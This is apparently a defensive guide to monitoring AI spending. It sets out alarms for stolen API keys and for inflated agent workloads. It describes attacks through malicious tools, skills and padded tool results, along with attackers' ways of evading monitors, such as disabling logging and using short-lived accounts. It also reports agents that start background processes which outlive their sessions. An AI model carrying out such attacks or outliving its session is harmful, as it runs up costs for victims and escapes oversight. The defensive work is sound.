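When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false, even if it is right 99% of the time. Suppose a company handles one million sessions, of which ten are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions and nine or ten malicious ones.

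| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 800 hours of work to find nine or ten attacks. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. A perfect detection rate would add at most one more real alarm in this example. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

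Axelsson reached a similar figure for ordinary computer networks. His example is a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, 66% of alarms would be genuine if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Judging from studies of power stations and other industrial plants, he expected most operators to stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

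A theft is easier to detect when it involves many sessions on one key. If a thief runs 3,000 sessions, the detector has 3,000 chances to flag one, and an alarm based on the whole key can combine the results. Malicious sessions spread thinly over many customers' accounts are much harder to separate from false alarms.

### Combining signals and grouping alarms

A company can cut false alarms sharply by raising an alarm only when two detectors flag the same session. Suppose a second detector also catches 95% of malicious sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, only about 100 harmless sessions will trigger both, along with nine malicious ones. About one alarm in 12 is then real, compared with one in 1,050 for the first detector alone.

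The improvement from requiring two detectors to trigger depends on their mistakes being unrelated. Input tokens and estimated cost are a poor pair because a long document raises both. If 10,000 harmless sessions trigger the first detector and a fifth of them also trigger the second, 2,000 false alarms remain. Better pairs use different evidence, such as a jump in tokens and a gap between the provider's token count and the company's own, or a padded tool result and an unusual number of tool calls.

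*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. For resource alarms, waiting an hour for a second signal costs little if a key is using an extra $2 an hour, but it would have cost the Gemini developers in Mexico about $1,715. Very large jumps should therefore go straight to a person, and only smaller ones should wait for confirmation.

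Grouping alarms reduces the number that people have to read. If a new release makes 600 sessions on 200 keys look abnormal, the on-call engineer needs one message that names the release, with the 600 sessions attached. The monitor can group alarms that share a key, an agent version or a tool and occur within the same hour. The message should also show which keys' use rose much more than the rest of the group's, because a stolen key is easier to miss when a release sets off many alarms. If a group keeps growing after someone has looked at it, the monitor should send a new alert.

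### A starter set of alarms

The table gives a first set of alarms for a company with a few hundred keys. "Now" means the alarm should wake someone if necessary. The session-growth thresholds are the middle setting from Zhang and colleagues, and the cut-off of 3.5 comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin. The other thresholds are starting points to adjust.

| Alarm | Metric | Window | Threshold | Urgency |
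|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused key | Requests on a key that should be idle, including refused ones | 1 minute | 1 request | Now |
| Fast spending | Estimated cost per key | Past hour, updated every minute | Twice the key's usual cost for a whole day, and at least $20 | Now |
| Refused requests | 429 errors per key | 5 minutes | 100, and 10 times the usual number | Now |
| Missing records | Scheduled test calls | 10 minutes | Two in a row fail to appear | Now |
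| Growing session | Input tokens added since the previous call | Each call | More than 10,000, or more than 2,000 and three times the first input | Now, for that session |
| Unusual hour | Tokens per key | 1 hour | Robust score of 3.5 against the same hour in past weeks, and at least twice the median | Within an hour |
| Unusual ratio | Output per input token, tool calls per session, cost per completed task | 1 hour with at least 50 sessions | Less than half or more than twice the baseline | Same day |
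| Small lasting rise | Tokens per key | Hourly CUSUM | *k* = 0.5, *h* = 6 | Same day |
| Bulk retrieval | Documents returned per user | 1 day | 10 times the median for users with the same task | Same day |
| Count mismatch | Provider's tokens minus the company's, per key | 1 hour, once the provider's data is complete | 5%, and at least 100,000 tokens | Same day |
| Unexplained GPU work | Measured power minus expected power | 15 minutes | 100 W with no scheduled job | Same day |
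| Slow drift | Tokens per key | 1 week | Twice the total of four weeks earlier | Weekly review |

The fast-spending alarm is the most important to set up first. The Mexican team normally spent about $6 a day, so its threshold would have been the $20 minimum, which the thief passed in about 42 seconds. If the usage data lagged by five minutes, the alarm would have gone off after the thief had spent about $160 of the eventual $82,314.

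Before switching the alarms on, the company should test them against at least four weeks of its own records and count how often each would have gone off. If its staff can investigate five alarms a day and the test produces 40 a day, it should raise the thresholds of the same-day alarms first. Those catch slower and usually less expensive problems, so a delay in those alarms does less harm than a delay in the ones marked "now".

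## Recognising stolen model access

A spending alarm goes off only after a thief has started to spend. Thefts of model access often begin with requests that are free or cost a fraction of a cent, and many of these leave a record with the cloud or model provider. Someone who monitors those records may be able to stop a theft before it costs much.

Security companies call the use of stolen model access LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which attackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig, a cloud security company, defines it as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted LLMs "via compromised credentials, APIs, or exposed endpoints". Sysdig introduced the name in 2024 in *LLMjacking* and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, a figure that losses from attacks have since exceeded.

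### Six stages and their records

The table shows the signs of a theft in the order a defender could see them. The log events it names are from AWS, and Red Canary lists them among the requests that attackers make.

| Stage | Record that shows it | Has the cost moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Key exposed | An alert from a program that scans code for keys; odd requests in web server logs | No |
| Key tested | A very short model call, or a refused one, in the provider's log | By less than a cent |
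| Models listed | `ListFoundationModels` in the cloud activity log | No |
| Limits or logging changed | New keys, permissions, quotas or alert settings in the cloud activity log | Usually not |
| Heavy use | `InvokeModel` or `InvokeModelWithResponseStream` in the activity log; calls and tokens per key | Yes, though cost reports may lag by a day or more |
| Resale | Calls on one identity from many networks, at all hours, on unrelated subjects | Yes, and it keeps rising |

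A thief may skip some of these stages. An API key from a model company usually lets its holder call models and do little else, so the thief can go straight from a test to heavy use. Cloud credentials often also allow changes to the account, and those changes leave more records. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes a case, investigated by FortiGuard Labs, in which someone used an administrator's AWS key to create a new identity, subscribe it to models and start calling them.

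### Exposure and testing

According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), Amazon's threat intelligence team reported on 13 November 2026 that attackers were using AI agents to scan for exposed gateways that hold API keys. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three AI systems, including a LiteLLM gateway, and found that the attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power they could make money from.

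Keeping the provider's key in a gateway leaves fewer programs that can leak it, but makes the gateway a target. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, lists a LiteLLM flaw that attackers used to turn ordinary gateway keys into administrator keys. A company should therefore set an alarm on role changes inside its gateway and keep comparing the gateway's token counts with the provider's.

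On 2 December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed an attack on its service. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about two weeks trying to steal cloud credentials for two top models on Bedrock. The activity began in late October, and Perplexity flagged it on 2 November, when newly registered accounts started probing its APIs and the features that fetch outside web pages. At its peak, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second. Perplexity blocked it, but the attacker's exposed server showed that the agent had broken into two other companies. Token counts would not have revealed the attempted theft, because the agent never got access to Bedrock, so Perplexity had to detect it from the pattern of requests to its own service.

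Sometimes the cloud provider notices an exposed key before its owner does. AWS has a quarantine policy that restricts what a compromised key can do. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the policy has also blocked Bedrock since 2 October 2024. If the policy appears on an identity, the owner should assume that someone else has the key, even if the key's usage looks normal.

A company can also plant decoy keys that look real but that its own programs never use. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes a group of decoy servers holding such keys. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 decoy AWS keys and tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of taking it. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment in which researchers leaked working AWS keys on public websites. Bots checked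 what each key could do and then tried to call models.

These tests are too small to trigger a spending alarm. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) describes a group that collected API keys from public code and tested each by asking a model for a single token of output. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) notes that the victim's detection tools missed the tests. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a call with ten input tokens and one output token costs about a hundredth of a cent. A thief could make 1,000 such calls for 12 cents, far below the $20 minimum in the starter set of alarms.

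An alarm on the pattern of calls can detect these tests. A single request on an unused key is enough to trigger it. On a busy key, the trigger can be calls with an output limit of a few tokens, if such calls are unusual for that key. Duggan also suggests looking for requests with the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) at zero. That is weak evidence by itself, because many ordinary programs use zero to get consistent answers.

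The online shop from the earlier examples has a simpler check. Every genuine call from its support assistant includes a 1,450-token system prompt, so a call with ten input tokens on the same key must come from something else. The check has to count cached input tokens too, or it will flag genuine calls whose system prompt came from the cache.

### Listing models and changing settings

After checking that stolen cloud credentials work, a thief may request a list of the models the account can use. A finished program, such as a support assistant, has little reason to do this because its developers have already chosen its model. Developers often list models themselves, so an alarm for such requests should cover only keys that belong to finished programs.

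The way someone makes a request can also be suspicious. Permiso, a security company, set up a decoy AWS account and saw attackers use nine types of request to Bedrock. People normally make most of these only through AWS's website, according to SC Media, but the attackers sent them from programs. An activity log that records the client program can show whether a request came from the website or from another program.

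Attackers also check whether their prompts are being logged. Bedrock can store full prompts and answers, but only if the customer turns this on. The Cloud Security Alliance describes attackers who send `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` to find out whether logging is on, and try to disable it if it is. A request to read this setting is harmless when it comes from a tool that audits cloud settings, which normally runs on a schedule under its own identity. An attempt to turn logging off deserves an immediate alarm.

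Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers use stolen developer accounts to create API keys, switch on models, remove billing limits and disable usage alerts and logging. A spending cap offers little protection against someone who has permission to remove it. Notices about changed limits should therefore go to at least one person who doesn't use the affected account, and activity logs to a separate account that developers can't edit.

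A company that doesn't use AI can also be a victim. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never turned on the model service, David writes. The attackers switched on Bedrock or the Gemini API and ran up charges in "minutes or hours". Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation of an LLM service as a critical security incident, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. An alert for unauthorised activation needs no baseline, so a company can set it up before it has any usage data.

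Some thieves try to avoid alarms set on individual identities. Sugue describes an attacker who created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's charges on the cloud provider's billing page. Each new account has no past usage to compare against and may be deleted before an hourly check runs. The monitor should therefore also total usage across the whole billing account and raise an alarm when a service account calls a model within minutes of being created.

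The Cloud Security Alliance reports that attackers also spread calls across regions, the areas in which a cloud provider groups its data centres. A monitor that covers only the region the victim normally uses would miss calls made in other regions. Duggan mentions that attackers have also linked their own cloud projects to a victim's billing account. The victim's bill would then rise while the totals for its known projects stayed normal, so the monitor also needs an alarm for newly linked projects.

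### Heavy use, and the near-$1 million charge

By this stage the token counts have risen sharply. Google reported fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", with totals at some organisations reaching $1 million before the attackers lost access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). The victims worked in financial services, retail, technology and transportation. Duggan notes that Google didn't say how many incidents or victims there were, so these figures from large cases can't be used to estimate a typical loss.

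In one case, an attacker used stolen keys to supply a resale service called Jet Night and made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second on average. News reports disagree about how much those calls cost. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million*, writes that the calls left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. Duggan also links the calls to that charge. Sugue reports the calls and the charge separately, and Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, cites a different news outlet for the charge.

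The two figures probably belong to the same incident, but the charge probably built up over a longer theft that included the eight-hour burst. A million dollars for 500,000 calls would be $2 a call. At Fable 5.2's prices, a request of the average size in Nixon and colleagues' data costs about 6 cents, so 500,000 of them would cost about $31,000. Calls can cost $2 if the inputs are very long (about 250,000 uncached tokens), and coding agents sometimes send that much. But if Google had seen nearly $1 million in charges in eight hours, it would probably have reported a higher figure than "exceeding $100,000 in a single day".

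Unit 42 also reports nearly $1 million in charges from cases where attackers connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. Some of its cases involved new-api, an open-source gateway that also appears in Google's report. The two reports may overlap, so adding their figures together could double-count some cases.

Thieves don't always use a key so heavily. In August 2024, researchers counted about 75,000 successful calls over 48 hours in one campaign, according to Wiz. That is 26 calls a minute, about a fortieth of the rate in the Jet Night case. At 6 cents a call, it would cost about $98 an hour. The fast-spending alarm would catch this in about 12 minutes on a key that normally has little spending, but it might never go off on a key that normally costs $500 a day. On a busy key, a better clue would be that the calls came from 12 networks.

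### What resale looks like in the data

Google found that one set of criminals often steals access and another sells it. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and pass customers' requests through it. Markovic writes that a service called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concluded that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

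Unit 42 calls similar services "transfer stations" and found many advertised on Chinese-language marketplaces. Many customers are developers looking for cheap access, although some may use the access to copy a model. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes Claude tokens on sale in China for as little as 10% of the usual price. Sellers have sources besides stolen keys, so a low price doesn't prove theft.

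When a thief resells stolen access, requests from many users appear under one identity. A key once used to answer questions about refunds may be used to write code in one call and translate a novel in the next. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes a campaign in which Permiso recorded full prompts and answers and quickly found that the attacker was running a sexual role-play chat service. Such records are very strong evidence, but they are available only if the company stores prompts, and the thief is already running up charges by the time they show the misuse.

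A resale service with customers in many time zones also has no quiet hours, so the theft is much easier to detect at night, when the shop's own use is low. The shop's support key normally uses about 2 million tokens an hour on a Tuesday morning and 100,000 at 3 a.m. If a reseller adds a steady 1 million an hour, the morning total rises to 3 million, which has a robust score of only about 2.2 and raises no alarm. The 3 a.m. total rises to 1.1 million, 11 times its usual level.

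Names in logs can be misleading. Markovic describes an attacker who registered a web address resembling the name of one of the victim's internal machines, then used it to route the company's AI access to a resale site called newapi.pro. A program that compares each name with an exact list of the company's machines would catch this address, which someone skimming a list of connections could easily miss.

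### Signals, ranked

Signals rank higher if they appear early, have few harmless explanations and are hard for a thief to avoid. The ranking is a judgement, and a company should adjust it after testing the signals on its own records.

| Rank | Signal | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any use of a decoy key | An employee or a security tool found it and tried it | Ask the few people who know about the decoy |
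| 2 | Changed limits, alerts or logging, or a newly enabled model service | A product launch or a planned change | Phone the person whose account made the change |
| 3 | Unfamiliar network | A new office, a moved server, an employee travelling | Compare the address with the company's own list |
| 4 | Refused calls | A lower limit, an expired permission, a retry loop | See whether they come from a known server |
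| 5 | Unfamiliar model or region | An upgrade, a developer's test, automatic routing by the provider | Check recent releases and routing settings |
| 6 | Very short test calls | Scheduled test calls, programs that need only a yes or no | Look for a regular schedule and a known server |
| 7 | Round-the-clock use | Overseas customers, nightly jobs, long-running agents | Compare with the job schedule and customers' locations |
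| 8 | Unrelated prompts | Customers who go off topic, employees experimenting | See whether the call includes the usual system prompt |
| 9 | Unfamiliar client program | A software update | Check recent releases |

A call from an unfamiliar network is a strong sign of theft when the key belongs to a server, because servers tend to call from a small set of addresses. It is a much weaker sign for keys on employees' laptops, which connect from homes, hotels and trains. Unit 42 published 12 addresses that had made malicious calls. These are useful for searching old logs, but thieves can easily rent new addresses.

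Refused calls help reveal a stolen key because the thief often doesn't know what the key allows. The thief may try models the account hasn't enabled, or keep sending requests after reaching a rate limit, as in the $6,909 Gemini case.

Unrelated prompts rank low here because they appear late and can be detected only if prompts are stored, though they would rank near the top if certainty were the only criterion. They can also come from people persuading a customer-support chatbot to write code for them, which Google distinguishes from LLMjacking. Those requests pass through the company's own application, so they carry its system prompt and a user ID, which a thief calling the provider directly has no reason to include.

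The client program is last because the caller chooses what name to send. The machines that took hrbrmstr's decoy keys falsely identified themselves as a web crawler called GrokBot. Unit 42 lists a client name beginning "Go-http-client" as a warning sign, but ordinary programs written in the Go language also send that name by default, so an alarm on it alone would flag many legitimate programs.

Most of these signals require the caller's network address, the region, the client program or the output limit, which a basic usage record leaves out. When a provider key is stolen, only the provider can supply these details. If the provider's usage data contains only the key, the model and the token counts, the company can still check for unfamiliar models, very short calls and round-the-clock use.

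Some pairs of these signals are weak evidence of theft because one harmless event can cause both. For example, the same software release often introduces a new model and a new client program. A call to a new model from an unfamiliar network at 3 a.m. is harder to explain and should alert someone immediately, even if they are asleep.

An early signal saves more money the longer the thief waits before using the key heavily. If heavy use begins within minutes, as in Unit 42's cases, a test call might trigger an alarm only ten minutes before the fast-spending alarm would. At the spending rate of the Gemini theft in Mexico, those ten minutes would save less than $300. If one group steals the key and sells it to another, days may pass between the test and the first large charge, and an alarm on the test call could prevent the entire loss. The benefit is also large for a company that relies on its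 cloud provider's cost alerts, because the next warning could come a day later.

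## Recognising inflated requests and runaway agents

Inflated requests, unlike calls made with a stolen key, come from the company's own software. The key, network address and system prompt therefore all look normal, and only the amount of work per task changes. The extra work can build up in one long answer, in text that a tool or document adds to the input, or in a loop of calls.

| Where the work builds up | What rises | What can stay normal |
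|---|---|---|
| One long answer or reasoning trace | Output tokens per call, duration, share of calls that stop at the output limit | Input tokens, number of calls |
| Text from a tool or document | Size of tool results, input tokens on every later call | Output tokens, number of calls |
| A loop of calls | Model and tool calls per session, total input tokens | Size of each answer and each tool result |

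### One long answer

A short question can be expensive if the answer is very long. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for 20-token prompts that would keep a model writing until it reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. Finding one cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The team then attacked its own server, which ran a small model on four old consumer GPUs and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. It sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow. Each prompt took about four minutes to process, so by the fourth minute roughly 40 were running at once. Memory use on the busiest GPU rose from at most 4 GB to 8 GB, and after 80 prompts many requests failed or timed out. Li and colleagues report that throughput can fall to 1% of normal. A modern data-centre server could handle many more of these prompts, but its records would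 show a similar pattern of short inputs, very long outputs and a growing wait for the first token.

A count of requests would miss this attack, so a better signal is the share of calls in which the model stopped because it reached the output limit. The online shop's support assistant writes answers of about 200 tokens, so even a few such calls on its key would be strange, though they would be less surprising on a key that developers use to generate code.

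Very long answers can also have innocent causes. Chen, Li and colleagues found in *NaturalSloth* that attackers often don't need oddly worded prompts, because ordinary-looking instructions for an impractical task can also produce excessive output. A customer could write such instructions by accident. Some models also get stuck on normal questions. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) shows a small reasoning model repeating itself endlessly on two problems from a mathematics competition. One call that reaches the output limit is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though dozens from one account, each with a different short prompt, are much harder to explain innocently.

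### Why a tool result costs more than once

Each model call usually includes all earlier tool results, as the first section explained. Over *N* calls, the first result is part of *N* − 1 inputs, the second of *N* − 2, and the last of only one, which adds up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2 appearances. With a first input of *P* tokens and results of *T* tokens each, the total input is

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*.

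Suppose the initial prompt *P* is 2,000 tokens and each tool result *T* is 5,000 tokens. A session of four calls processes 8,000 + 6 × 5,000 = 38,000 input tokens, and a session of 20 calls processes 40,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000. The longer session has five times as many calls but 26 times as much input. Its 19 tool results contain only 95,000 tokens, so most of the total is text that the model has already processed.

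Long sessions are more dangerous than long results because doubling *N* can nearly quadruple the total, while doubling *T* at most doubles it.

Caching changes the bill considerably. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, and leaving out output and any fee for writing to the cache, the two sessions compare as follows:

| | 4 calls | 20 calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 38,000 | 990,000 | 26 times |
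| New input tokens | 17,000 | 97,000 | 5.7 times |
| Input cost without caching | $0.30 | $7.92 | 26 times |
| Input cost if all old text is cached | $0.14 | $0.95 | 6.8 times |

Caching makes old text cheap to reread, but the company still pays full price for each new tool result and for all output. Caching also doesn't reduce the number of calls or the space old text takes up in the context window, so the last input in the longer session is still 97,000 tokens. Because caching shrinks the increase in cost from 26 times to about seven, an alarm based on dollars needs a lower threshold than one based on tokens.

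Two alarms from the starter set would miss the 20-call session. The growing-session alarm would fire here only if the token count rose by more than 6,000 between calls, but each call adds only 5,000. The alarm on tool calls per session uses an average. If 49 sessions make three tool calls each and one makes 19, the average rises only from 3 to 3.3.

Keeping a running total of tokens for each session closes this gap. If the normal session uses 38,000 input tokens, the company could set an alarm at five times that, or 190,000. The runaway session would pass it on the ninth call, after spending about 37 cents on input with caching. Coding agents need a higher multiple. Bai and colleagues found that one harmless run can use 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

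### Padded tool results

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of padding in a small test for *Persistent Billable State*. An agent used a tool to look up a three-page document, and the team added 400 tokens of useless text to the tool's results. When they padded only the first result, each of the three later model calls was still about 400 tokens longer than in a harmless session. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent found the right answer in all eight sessions, but the team excluded two from the token comparison because their input counts jumped for unknown reasons.

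Padding this small would not trigger the growing-session alarm. The clearest sign is a tool result that is larger than usual for that tool.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, most of them under attack, across six model families. The largest total input was 14,293 times the size of that session's first input. Only 69 attacks and nine harmless sessions had a listed price, out of a larger set of 256 sessions. Among those, the most expensive attack cost $3.404 and the most expensive harmless session $0.025. The harmless sessions had a different task, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

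Attacks had much less effect in short sessions. In four-turn sessions, two kinds of attack raised the cost by 19% to 31% compared with harmless sessions of the same length. A third, which starts with small results and makes them longer later, raised it by less than 1% on one provider and lowered it on the other. An attacker therefore needs the agent to keep going. On Llama 3.3 70B, sessions under the most direct attack ended within two turns, and their total input averaged about 23 times the first input, compared with 386 times for the attack that started small.

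A malicious third-party tool can also covertly use the victim's agent for the attacker's own computing, as *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. This kind of attacker has little reason to run up the largest possible bill, so the extra tokens may stay within normal variation. Output unrelated to the user's task would be stronger evidence than token use, especially if the agent sends it back to the tool that requested it.

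### Loops of calls

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested malicious tool servers that withhold the real answer while prompting the agent to make more calls. They ran 464 queries on six models in a simulator and compared the output token counts with those for the same queries on harmless servers. Mistral Large's output grew the most, from an average of 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase for any model was a factor of about 66.

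Nearly all the extra output was in the tool calls, so a chart of answer lengths would not show it. The attack was much easier to detect from hardware measurements. Peak use of the GPUs' KV cache, which was below 1% in most cases, rose to between 35% and 74%. Energy use rose by 100 to 560 times, and other work on the same GPUs ran at about half its usual speed.

A loop can also pass through several tools. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious tools to the 44 ordinary ones available to a coding agent called Qwen-Code. They ran seven programming problems five times each on five models. The malicious tools multiplied the total of input and output tokens by between 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 142.4 for MiniMax-M2, which went from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. Running time rose less, by a factor of 2.6 to 27.5. Each call looked reasonable by itself,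 so an investigator would need the order of the tool calls to see the agent returning to the same tools.

Some attacks put their instructions in a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for one kind of task. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and tested it with three models. Total input was 2.74 to 16.40 times the median for normal requests to the same model. These results replace the figures that Zhang and colleagues cite from an earlier version of the study, which were 6 to 7 times, and about 9 times in a case that failed.

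The skill was meant to make the agent write long sequences, but DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a short script to produce them instead. The model still used at least 2.7 times the normal input because it made extra calls. At the strongest setting, its uncached input rose by only 52% while its cached input tripled. A monitor that counts only uncached tokens would have missed most of the increase.

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SKILLBLOAT*, rewrote 50 real skills for coding agents and tested each on one task. They compared the total input and output with the average of three runs of the original skill. Across four combinations of agent and model, the average increase ranged from 5.42 to 10.15 times, and the highest was 75.86 times. With GPT-5.5, the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

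These averages use only the most expensive of about 20 attack runs for each skill. Harmless runs also vary widely, so some of the increase may be chance. The medians, between 4.0 and 6.1 times, are a better guide to a typical result, although they also use only the most expensive runs. The rewritten skills add checks, retries and longer reports. A company can look for these additions by comparing the scripts and tools an agent runs before and after a skill is updated.

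An attacker may not need a malicious tool or skill if the agent's own code lacks proper limits. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a system that searches agents for such flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. These flaws can exhaust system resources as well as tokens, so a company should also monitor memory, disk space and processor time on the machine that runs the agent.

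### Why the factors cannot be ranked

The figures for padding (14,293 times) and looping tools (142 times) come from studies that count different things and divide by different reference values, so they don't show that padding is a hundred times worse.

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | The same queries with harmless servers | 66 to 658 times |
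| Lee and colleagues | Input and output tokens | The same problems without malicious tools | 5.5 to 142.4 times |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | The median normal request | 2.74 to 16.40 times |
| Zheng and Chen | Input and output tokens in the most expensive attack run | The average of three runs with the original skill | 5.42 to 10.15 times on average, 75.86 at most |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens | The first input of the same session | Up to 14,293 times |

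The 20-call session from the earlier example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each call also produces 200 output tokens and the normal session has four calls.

| Measure | Factor for the same session |
|---|---|
| Total input, divided by its first input | 495 |
| All tokens, divided by the normal session's | 26 |
| Cost with caching, divided by the normal session's | 6.5 |
| Output tokens, divided by the normal session's | 5 |

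On the first measure, even the normal four-call session scores 19. A factor can also be large because the reference is small. The 658-fold increase started from 87 tokens, and the resulting 57,255 output tokens would cost about $2.29 at Fable 5.2's prices. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.6 had a smaller increase, 101-fold, but used 33.8 million tokens. A company estimating its own risk should compare the absolute numbers with those from its own normal sessions.

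### Why users may not complain

Several of these attacks leave the final answer correct. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B completed 98.1% of tasks with harmless servers. Under attack, 96.2% of queries both showed the inflated behaviour and ended with the right answer. Zheng and Chen found that completion rates rose slightly in three of their four combinations, perhaps because the extra checks sometimes helped. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents, also generates attacks that add reasoning or tool calls while the agent still completes the task correctly.

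Filters that look for harmful content don't help much either. Zhou and colleagues gave full session records to two models trained to judge safety, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The text in those sessions was harmless apart from its cost.

Users might notice a delay. The attack added 24 seconds to one of Dong and colleagues' sessions and 56 seconds to another. Whether users can see the reason depends on the interface. A chat window may list every tool call, while a terminal shows only brief progress messages. If the job is scheduled, there may be nobody watching.

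Other attacks do make the answers worse. In Lee and colleagues' study, three of the models fell below 10% accuracy on a programming test. On a test of hard science questions, most models stayed close to their usual accuracy but used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. Complaints are therefore worth checking against usage data, but a lack of complaints does not show that usage is normal.

### Faults that look the same

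Agents can also run up these bills without an attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. A quarter were retries with no limit, 23.5% were repeated tool calls, and 20.6% were conversations between agents with no maximum length. Fewer than 1% of projects had a confirmed loop, but the search covered only loops visible in the code, and reviewers later found seven that it had missed.

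One of the 68 was in a virtual-assistant template published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the template's code adds a short message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Hou and colleagues found the problem by reading the code and don't report what it cost anyone. In a trace, the loop would appear as a run of model calls with no tool calls between them, almost no output, and an input that grows by the same few tokens each time.

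A retry storm starts when a service fails. Suppose the shop's order database goes down. A software library tries each lookup three times, the shop's code calls the library three times, and the agent asks for the lookup three times. Every customer question then produces 27 lookups. The trace shows errors followed by extra calls, across all users at once, and the calls fall again when the database recovers.

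Failed tool calls can also make the input grow. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes error loops in which each failure adds the conversation history and system prompt to the input again. If every failure added a full copy of everything so far, the input would double each time, and a 4,000-token input would pass a million tokens after eight failures. Ordinary tool results make the input grow by a roughly steady amount per call, so doubling is a strong sign of this bug.

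Some agents never recognise that they are finished. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents this in agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents had conversations that kept consuming resources. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process can keep running after the session that started it ends, so the session's token count may look normal. The monitor should therefore list processes that are still running after their session has ended.

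Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that are reasonable on their own can work badly together, which can lead to longer sequences of actions and higher token costs. A company that connects a new tool should therefore watch the cost of all its tasks, including those that don't use the tool.

### Telling an attack from a fault

An investigator can't identify the cause from the total alone. In the first section's example, the shop's average support session rose from 9,000 tokens to 45,000. Two model calls with an order record about 36,000 tokens longer than usual would produce that total, but so would about eight calls with records of normal size. A trace immediately shows which happened. The investigator then has to find out why the record grew or why the agent kept calling the model.

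Exact repeats are a useful sign of a runaway agent. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. In its example, an agent searches for unvisited servers three times without marking the server it found, so the second and third searches return nothing new. A monitor can detect repeats by removing formatting differences from each call and its result, then storing a fingerprint of the pair.

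Harmless agents repeat themselves too. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and 70% on tasks of eleven or more. Some agents were checking a result they already had, and others were fetching information again because the software had shortened their history to save space. An alarm for any repeat would flag most long sessions. The monitor should compare the number of repeats with the usual number for tasks of similar length, and ignore tools that an agent is supposed to check repeatedly, such as one that reports whether a job has finished.

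Many repeated calls probably indicate a fault more often than an attack. In several of the attacks above, something changes in each call, such as a page number, so a check for identical calls would miss them. The table lists other features that help.

| Trace feature | More likely a fault | More likely an attack | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it started | After the company's own release or an outage | After a change to an outside tool, skill or document | The tool's maker may have released a bug |
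| Who is affected | Every session on one agent version | Sessions that used one tool, document or account | A compromised tool may be one that every session uses |
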